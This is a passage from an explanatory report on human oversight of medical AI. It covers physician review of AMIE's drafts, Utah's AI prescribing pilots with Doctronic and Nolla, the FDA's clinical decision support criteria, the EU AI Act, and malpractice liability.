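The reviewers dealt with a significant error in 7 of AMIE's 60 cases, but another 12 had a serious problem after review. They therefore resolved 7 of the 19 cases with a serious problem, or 37%, which is close to the catch rate of 25% to 35% in the small study of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The 37% is only a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewers caught, because the last row includes some wrong decisions as well as missed errors.

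The raters also thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half of AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, which could mean changing too little or changing a message that was fine.

Sixty cases are too few to test whether review stops rare disasters, which is one of the main arguments for it. If one draft in 200 were dangerous, a sample this size would have only about a 26% chance of including one. A physician who made the average draft slightly worse could still be worth having if she caught the dangerous ones.

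### Errors that got through

Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected statements that the patient had never made, which makes sense because they could check the notes against the transcript. These invented statements appeared about as often in AMIE's notes (12.5%) as memory errors did in the clinicians' notes (14% to 21%).

Omissions were harder to eliminate. All three groups often failed to recommend urgent or in-person care when the patient needed it. Reviewers frequently added this advice, but the raters still found cases where it was missing.

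For example, the woman with stomach pain took ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed, for her headaches. The approved message told her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who saw the same fictional patient wrote in the plan that she should avoid that group of drugs, but the message to her didn't mention it either. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that AMIE's reviewer didn't add the name or dose of the acid-reducing medicine.

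We can't tell from this study whether the reviewers relied on AMIE too much because, unlike the researchers in Pakistan, its researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts. The reviewers corrected a smaller share of the problem cases when AMIE had written the draft (7 of 19) than when a clinician had (37 of 73). They may have trusted AMIE's fuller, better-written notes too readily, or AMIE's remaining errors may have been harder to find. With so few cases, the difference could also easily be chance.

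Hiding the author's identity made the comparison fairer, but it also removed something that would matter in a clinic. A physician who knows that AI wrote the draft might check it more carefully, or might assume that it had already considered everything. (Some may have guessed anyway, since AMIE's notes were much longer.)

### What the reviewer can't see or ask

*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes how a physician who meets a patient notices the patient's walk, breathing and signs of discomfort. The hypothetical man with pneumonia might need a hospital bed depending on how he is breathing, but the reviewer of a text chat has only what he typed.

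The reviewing physician also depends on AMIE's choice of questions. AMIE covered 64% of the "red flag" questions that could point to serious illness, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups. Even a good clinician wouldn't ask all of them, but the reviewer can't tell from the transcript how the patient would have answered the rest. AMIE also often left the measurements section empty, although the actors could report things like temperature and pulse.

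In the stomach pain case, AMIE never asked about blood in the vomit. The patient mentioned it when AMIE invited her to add anything it had missed, which supports including that step. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked about it directly, and also learned that the patient had passed black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. That clinician also asked for her pulse and blood pressure, which help show how serious a bleed is.

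Reviewers who suspected a gap could only send the message or request another consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted to be able to phone the patient, schedule tests or call an ambulance. Some might have made different decisions if they could have asked one quick question, so the high acceptance rate may partly reflect the design of the screen.

### Time saved and independent judgment

Reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison was not randomised. Typing is also slower than talking, so the saving over a normal appointment could be smaller. Reviewing AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because there was more to read.

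The saving also shrinks when a case needs a consultation after all. If a consultation takes time $T$ and a share $r$ of reviewed cases go on to have one, the average physician time per case is

$$(0.6 + r)\,T$$

Review saves time as long as fewer than 40% of cases need the full consultation. At the simulation's rate of 6.7%, it saves about a third of the time, so if a consultation takes 20 minutes, the average falls to just over 13.

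This leaves some time for a physician to think for herself. The cockpit shows AMIE's diagnosis and plan beside the transcript, so she can read its conclusions before she has formed any of her own. It could instead show only the transcript at first and ask for her leading diagnosis and main worries. If that added two minutes, the average would still be just over 15 minutes, a saving of nearly a quarter. Nobody has tested this with AMIE, and trials of whether the doctor or the AI should go first have given mixed results.

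A bigger worry is whether busy physicians would read the transcript at all. The reviewers in the simulation knew they were in a study and had instructions to act as if they were responsible for the patient, and they still found editing mentally demanding. In Boston, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, partly because research staff had to email the documents separately. Those clinicians could still question the patient themselves at the appointment, but a physician who approved a plan without reading the transcript would not have that opportunity.

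Google's nationwide trial could provide better evidence. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) say in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that it will compare AI with standard practice for patients of Included Health, an American healthcare provider. To provide evidence about oversight, the trial would need to record which documents physicians open, what they change and which errors they miss, as well as how patients fare.

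## Utah's pilots of prescribing without a doctor's visit

Guardrailed AMIE leaves every decision about a patient to a physician, but Utah has approved several pilots that go further. In one, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, and in another, Nolla Health's AI prescribes new treatments for acne. Physicians in both pilots approve every prescription at first. If this phase goes well, the AI may send prescriptions to pharmacies itself, and physicians check them afterwards.

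### How Utah sets its own rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to let companies test AI that existing rules would block. The office can agree to relax a rule for one company, one product and one set of tasks. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement. In these pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The agreement lasts up to 12 months at first, and the office may extend it.

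The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The Division agreed not to take action against the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic complies with the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

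The office can end a pilot, and Doctronic can leave its own, at any time and for any reason. The state's medical licensing board cannot stop either pilot because it only advises. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed federal review before the pilot began.

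### Doctronic's renewals

A patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers her to a physician. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from a law firm, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

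The list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The software therefore could not renew either drug for the hypothetical man with pneumonia, because warfarin needs regular blood tests and levofloxacin is a short-course antibiotic.

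The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two other blood thinners, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. In May 2026 the office proposed that patients should have recent laboratory results on file to renew these drugs, which suggests they do need monitoring.

Under the agreement, physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them, all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since changed the first threshold from 250 patients to 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs. This is a big improvement, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average only about 1.3 patients per drug.

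Accounts of the second phase conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, which would mean physicians review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' renewals rather than all of them.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed the rest and usually agreed with the AI, which left about two that neither physician approved.

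Doctronic can therefore cite 97% agreement, but the review method favored a high figure. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise agreement but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

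Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The officials had also started an independent evaluation.

The AI seems to have erred towards caution. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical referrals unnecessary, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more cases. That would save patients some trouble, but the new version would need testing on the cases the old one referred.

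About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor to moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

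### The medical board's objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works, and that without these checks patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

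The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This answers the board well on the first phase, but much of the board's argument applies to later phases, when physicians would check only a sample of renewals.

In a fuller answer in its May memo, the office accepted that dispensing records leave out laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes that another doctor has stopped the drug. It also accepted that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. But it pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little review too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without contacting the prescriber.

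The right comparison for Doctronic is ordinary practice, in which many patients do not get a careful reassessment at every refill. However, nobody has yet shown that Doctronic's patients do as well as those who renew in the usual way, or that they take their medicines more reliably.

The office considered requiring access to patients' health records, but worried that this would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the records or arrange a free telehealth appointment, and ask patients who decline both why. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal and sending any positive answer to a physician. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list, and set up a working group with the board.

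### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and costs patients from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The software assesses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, then chooses from treatment pathways approved in advance. It can prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but not pills. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

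Oversight loosens in three stages, which public accounts describe differently:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's report | The state's general rules for such pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | A physician reviews prescriptions weekly |
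| 3 | Physicians review a weekly sample | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event |

Under the state's general rules, a company must also reach 95% agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stops", such as pregnancy, before moving to stage two. The office refers to "hundreds of cases" for this test, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

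Nolla reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. In an agreement rate, a slightly too strong cream counts the same as a dangerous mistake, so the separate rule about hard stops is probably more important for safety.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check $n$ prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

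$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true rate were 3%, 100 cases in a row would be clean about 5% of the time. A clean first stage would therefore rule out rates much above 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. This upper limit is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of consecutive clean cases.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 250 | about 1.2% |
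| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 1,250 | about 0.24% |

Even a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors per 10,000 prescriptions. The true rate could be far lower, but 500 cases are too few to show it.

These limits also hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. In the guardrailed AMIE study, reviewers resolved only about 37% of the cases with a serious problem. If Nolla's reviewers caught the same share, the limits would rise to about 8% after 100 cases and 1.6% after 500. Two reviewers who each caught 37% independently would together catch about 60%, which would lower the limit after 100 cases to about 5%. An acne prescription is much easier to check than a complete care plan, so the real catch rate should be higher. The state could measure it by planting known errors among the cases.

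### What sampling can detect

Once physicians review only a sample, most serious errors will reach patients without any physician having seen them. If physicians review a random share $f$ of prescriptions, the chance that their sample includes at least one of $k$ serious errors is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With a 10% sample, 29 serious errors would have to occur before there was a 95% chance that physicians had reviewed even one. With a 5% sample, it would take 59. These numbers don't depend on how many prescriptions the software writes, so a larger pilot reaches them sooner.

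Sampling is much better at detecting common problems. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 4% of prescriptions, and a software update raises this to 10%. If they review 100 prescriptions a week and investigate whenever they disagree with nine or more, they would have about a two-in-three chance of noticing the change in the first week. They would have a false alarm about one week in fifty.

Reviewers could find more of the dangerous errors with the same effort by checking every prescription for a blood thinner and fewer for allergy tablets. But a larger or better-chosen sample wouldn't help with errors that can't be seen in the record. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, or her rash only looks like acne in the photograph, a physician who reads the same record may approve the same cream. Asking patients later how they are doing would be more likely to reveal these mistakes.

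### More autonomy over fewer decisions

Doctronic's and Nolla's systems will have more autonomy than AMIE if they reach the later stages, but they make far fewer kinds of decisions. MIRA could choose from more than 85,000 actions in its test environment, whereas Nolla's software chooses among a few skin treatments and Doctronic's only decides whether to renew a drug or refer the patient.

This makes each decision easier to test and check, but omissions are still possible. Software may correctly renew a blood pressure tablet several times without detecting that the patient has developed a different illness. Doctronic's agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, who should catch some of these cases.

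The pilots may also expand to more kinds of decisions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system proves safe. Good results with tablets would be weak evidence about injections, which would need their own tests. The agreement does require written approval for such changes. Another newly approved company, Expect Fitness, plans to design exercise and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three newest pilots, including Expect Fitness's and Nolla's, could eventually operate without human review.

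### Insurance and responsibility

The state's relief from its licensing rules does not protect either company from lawsuits. Nolla's terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), are stricter than Doctronic's original ones in some respects:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' legal remedies | The agreement waives none | The agreement preserves remedies for physical harm, except as related to the relief granted |
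| Terms for users | Originally denied malpractice liability and capped damages; the state asked for changes in May 2026 | May not limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs |
| Insurance | The October 2025 agreement has no insurance clause | State policy requires insurance or self-insurance before the first patient |

Doctronic's original cap was the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which would be trivial compared with the cost of a serious bleed. The office now says publicly that all its prescribing agreements require malpractice cover for AI or self-insurance, so a later amendment may have added this to Doctronic's. The company says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). A self-insured company pays claims from its own money, which protects patients only if it has enough.

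A licensed physician's name also appears on every prescription, even if that physician never saw it. If physicians review a 10% sample, they would not see about nine prescriptions in ten. The office describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched", but Doctronic's agreement protects a physician from discipline for merely being the named prescriber. That protection doesn't cover lawsuits by patients. Marketplace reports that the signing doctor is normally responsible for any harm. In the same report, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI would also be responsible.

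## The US rule on when decision support becomes a medical device

Utah's waivers don't affect federal law on medical devices, which covers some software. Under that law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. In December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from these rules through the 21st Century Cures Act. Whether software that drafts care plans needs federal review depends largely on four criteria in that act, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of one of them.

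### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside device regulation. This table summarises how the FDA explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Using a radiologist's written report | Reading the X-ray itself |
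| 2. Information | It works with ordinary medical information about the patient, or with accepted sources such as guidelines | Using a potassium result in the record | Using data with no accepted link to the advice |
| 3. Advice | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of treatments | Advice to a patient, or a directive |
| 4. Review | The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, so she need not rely mainly on the software | Showing the guideline and how this patient fits it | Hiding which facts led to the advice |

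Software for diagnosis or treatment that fails even one criterion is a device. Its maker may then need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, although under separate policies the agency does not enforce these requirements for some lower-risk software. The health secretary can also issue a formal order bringing exempt software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

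Whether software counts as a device depends little on how much of a patient's care it covers. Polyp-detection software only draws boxes on a video, but it is a device because it analyses images. A sepsis alarm is also a device because it gives a specific, urgent warning, while an ordinary drug interaction alert is not. Software that plans a patient's whole treatment can fall outside device regulation if it uses only permitted inputs and its recommendations come with a good enough explanation.

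The first criterion also bears on Sara Gerke's question about whether Nolla's acne software is a device. The software assesses photographs of the patient's face, and the FDA counts dermatology images as medical images. On that reading, it would not qualify for the exemption. Doctronic's position is harder to judge because, as the law firm Covington notes, the guidance doesn't address AI-generated prescription renewals.

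### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes that sentence and notes that the FDA has since deleted it. The 2022 version also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a reason for software to fail the third criterion.

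The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. This policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, also covers some risk scores.

The FDA has not said that such software meets the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that it still fails that criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. Covington likewise finds that the agency hasn't changed how it interprets the statute. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software with a single recommendation can be "non-device" software, but the FDA's wording doesn't support this.

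Enforcement discretion is easier to lose than an exemption written into law. The guidance does not bind the agency or the public, and the FDA could withdraw the policy if it decided the risks were too high. By the time of an August press release (FDA, 2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas had replaced Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the change.

A directive still fails the third criterion. The FDA distinguishes advice that informs a professional's decision from output meant to replace or direct her judgment. "Consider levofloxacin at a reduced dose" is more like a recommendation, and "start levofloxacin now" is more like a directive. Many of the agency's examples of acceptable software include wording such as "for an HCP [health care professional] to consider" or say that the professional should review and finalise the output. Companies can easily add such wording to a screen,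 but it doesn't ensure that doctors will read the plan carefully.

### The examples on each side of the line

The FDA pairs examples of software it would leave alone with similar software it would regulate:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | The FDA would regulate |
|---|---|
| A recommended treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | The same software, if it also analyses PET scans |
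| The risk of future cardiovascular events | The risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| One recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | Pathways for acute back pain caused by trauma or another emergency |
| A specific antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same software, if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections |
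| The risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | The risk of death in hospital, based on near real-time measurements and meant to guide urgent care |

The first example is the closest to a complete care plan. The software can recommend drugs, taking account of the patient's other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. A health professional should review, revise and finalise the plan. If the software also analyses a PET scan, which can show brain activity or the build-up of certain proteins, the FDA would regulate it. But if a specialist reads the scan and the software uses the specialist's written report, the FDA would probably still not enforce its device rules, because it treats imaging reports as ordinary medical information.

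There are good reasons to regulate software that reads scans. A family doctor may be unable to check its reading, and the FDA has regulated such products for many years. But software that proposes treatment plans can be dangerous even if it doesn't analyse images. For example, the common dementia drug donepezil can slow the heart. If a plan recommended it to someone whose heart was already too slow, the patient could collapse.

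The examples on cardiovascular risk and back pain depend on urgency. A doctor usually has time to think about a patient whose back has hurt for six months, but a patient who has just fallen off a ladder may have a spinal injury. The FDA doesn't give a cutoff for urgency, and Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear what time frame a risk prediction can cover without needing review. A developer whose software predicts heart attacks over the next week would have to guess whether it needs review.

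### Time and information for an independent review

The fourth criterion is whether the professional can check the advice for herself. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how the maker developed and tested it. The software should also flag issues such as missing or unexpected data for each patient. The 2026 version allows a more general description of the method than before, and advises makers to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader.

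Software can offer doctors a list of options and still be regulated as a medical device. Two of the FDA's examples do this and count as devices only because they explain their advice poorly. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites but doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses from the patient's record or which factors most influenced the advice. The other ranks treatments for depression using published studies, but the doctor can't see the full reports or tell which studies best match the patient.

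The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently. It discussed automation bias under the third criterion in 2022 but now discusses it under the fourth. It considers both how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is.

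Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics publication. Newer medical evidence strengthens that concern, but it also suggests that the problem isn't limited to urgent decisions. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and those who received flawed recommendations still did worse. A doctor with a full waiting room may also have to hurry a decision that isn't urgent for the patient.

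The criterion is about what the maker intends the software to let doctors do, so it doesn't require evidence that doctors check the advice. Software that gives clear citations for its plans might meet the criterion even if most doctors never opened the citations.

It is also unclear what counts as an adequate explanation from a language model. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, and Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how products such as medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

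### One pneumonia plan in three versions

Suppose a company sells three versions of software that drafts a plan for the hypothetical man with pneumonia. The first works from his record, including the radiologist's report, single blood results and his list of medicines. The second also reads the X-ray. The third uses the same information as the first, but sends its orders to the pharmacy and laboratory without waiting for the doctor.

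| Criterion | Drafts from the record | Also reads the X-ray | Also places the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Met | Failed | Met |
| 2. Information | Met, if the sources are accepted ones | Failed, because of the X-ray | Met, if the sources are accepted ones |
| 3. Advice | Met by a list of options; failed by a single plan, but enforcement discretion may apply | Same, but discretion is not available | Failed |
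| 4. Review | Depends on the explanation and the urgency | Depends on the explanation and the urgency | Probably failed |
| Likely result | May avoid regulation | Regulated device | Probably a regulated device |

The first version has a fairly strong case for exemption if it offers options. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include software that suggests tests and treatments, based on guidelines, for adults with pneumonia symptoms. If the software writes one finished plan, its maker must rely on enforcement discretion and so has to believe that only one option is appropriate.

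Small additions could also change the result. If the software analysed the man's oxygen level every hour to detect deterioration, the FDA would treat the readings as a pattern, and the software would fail the first criterion. If it warned that he might have sepsis, it would be making an urgent, specific diagnosis. If it couldn't read the scanned letter that mentions warfarin, it should at least tell the doctor that its medicines list may be incomplete.

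The second version is a device because it reads the X-ray, even if it produces the same plan as the first. A company might avoid this by using a separate, authorised product to read the X-ray and giving its findings to the planning software. The FDA treats summary output from legally marketed image-detection software as medical information. Federal reviewers would then have checked the image-reading product, but not necessarily the planning software.

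None of the examples in the guidance involves software placing orders, so the result for the third version is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because software that acts before the doctor has seen the plan is replacing her judgment. If the orders wait for her signature, as they do in Epic's software, the case is much closer to the first version, though she might still sign without reading them.

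The FDA may eventually address this difference more directly. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency suggests rating risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The third version of the pneumonia software would rank higher on the first scale than the other two versions.

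The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this general approach and says the approach must cover systems that can initiate clinical orders. But the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so formal rules could take a while.

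MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way. If that is right, the language models doctors were using for care plans had not been reviewed as devices for that purpose.

### "Only one appropriate option" in a plan with many parts

Several law firms, including Arnold & Porter in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), point out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The term is hard to apply to one antibiotic and harder to apply to a care plan. A plan might have twelve items, and reasonable doctors could disagree about several of them.

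Suppose seven of the twelve items have only one acceptable choice and the other five have two each. If the choices are independent, there are $2^5 = 32$ acceptable plans. If "only one option" applies to the plan as a whole, this plan doesn't qualify, and very few detailed plans would. If it applies to each item, the software could give a single recommendation for seven items but would have to offer alternatives for the other five.

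The agency's examples suggest a looser reading. The plan for cognitive impairment takes account of the patient's preferences, which would make little difference if only one treatment were acceptable to begin with. The FDA may mean that only one option remains once the software has applied those preferences, or it may regard a whole plan as one recommendation. The guidance doesn't settle this, and the answer could determine whether most planning software needs review.

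The number of acceptable options can also change from patient to patient. Levofloxacin may be the only sensible antibiotic for someone with several drug allergies and one of four good choices for the next patient. But the FDA regulates software functions and does not rule on each plan they produce. A company could ask independent doctors to list every acceptable option in a sample of cases, then check how often its software gave a single answer when the doctors had listed several. The FDA doesn't ask for such a test in its guidance.

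Even a strict item-by-item rule would miss dangerous combinations and omissions, such as this man's missing clotting test.

Software could show alternatives only where there is a real choice. The FDA already accepts this for diagnosis. In one of its examples, the software lists several possible diagnoses in some cases and only one when the others are highly improbable. In a care plan, showing alternatives this way would show the doctor where her judgment matters most, but it would also give her more to read.

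### Whether the relaxation was a good idea

The old rule sometimes made software less helpful. Frier Levitt, another law firm, describes the criticism that developers had to build "artificial choice" into their tools when guidelines pointed to one best course. If only one antibiotic is safe for a patient, listing two worse ones could lead a hurried doctor to choose one of them. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who worried that developers would limit their AI's capabilities to avoid regulation.

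The old rule also gave patients only modest protection. Software can rank its options and still meet the third criterion, so a doctor could take the first option without considering the rest.

Even a ranked list shows the doctor that there is a choice. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) argues that authority may shift towards the software while liability stays with the physician. It also warns that companies under commercial pressure could interpret "clinically appropriate" aggressively because the term is undefined. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. They also find it unusual that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment.

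The lack of validation seems the more serious problem, and it predates the 2026 change. The four criteria set no minimum accuracy. The AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested varied widely in how often they made potentially severe errors, and the criteria would not by themselves separate the best system from the worst. The FDA recommends telling clinicians the results of validation studies, but a doctor would then have to decide whether those results were good enough. Restoring the requirement for a list wouldn't change that. A more useful condition might be an independent test of how often the software's plans contain or omit something dangerous.

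### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the US, software can be exempt from device regulation if its output can be independently reviewed. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Being able to stop it would matter much more for software that places orders than for software that drafts a plan. Makers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the Pakistani physicians did worse with flawed advice despite their training.

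The duty does not apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Most systems on the market by the new date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

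Medical devices may never come fully under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of rules would slow patients' access to new technology. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of regulated products. The July amendment made the same change for machinery, so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

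Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing and inspection companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the revision of EU medical device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament is due to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

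## How jurors and the law assign blame when AI has advised

FDA rules determine whether a company needs federal review before it sells planning software, but who pays if a plan injures a patient in the United States depends mostly on state law. The patient can sue the doctor, the hospital and the software company in the same case.

### Negligence and product liability

Most malpractice claims are negligence claims. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused his injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful clinician in the same position. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes how this standard has shifted from customary practice towards what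 a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. As AI advice becomes one of those resources, lawyers will probably argue more often that a careful doctor would have followed it.

A patient can lose a claim against a clearly careless doctor by failing to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose the man with pneumonia bleeds after taking levofloxacin with his warfarin, and nobody ordered the early clotting test. American courts traditionally ask whether the test would more likely than not have prevented the bleed. If it would have prevented only 40% of such bleeds, he loses under that rule, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

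A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it installs planning software without checking that the software can read the hospital's records. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital responsible for their mistakes.

In a product liability claim, the patient tries to show that the software's defective design or inadequate warnings injured him. In theory he needn't prove that the company was careless, but many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. Makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient, and a company that sells planning software to hospitals would probably try the same defence.

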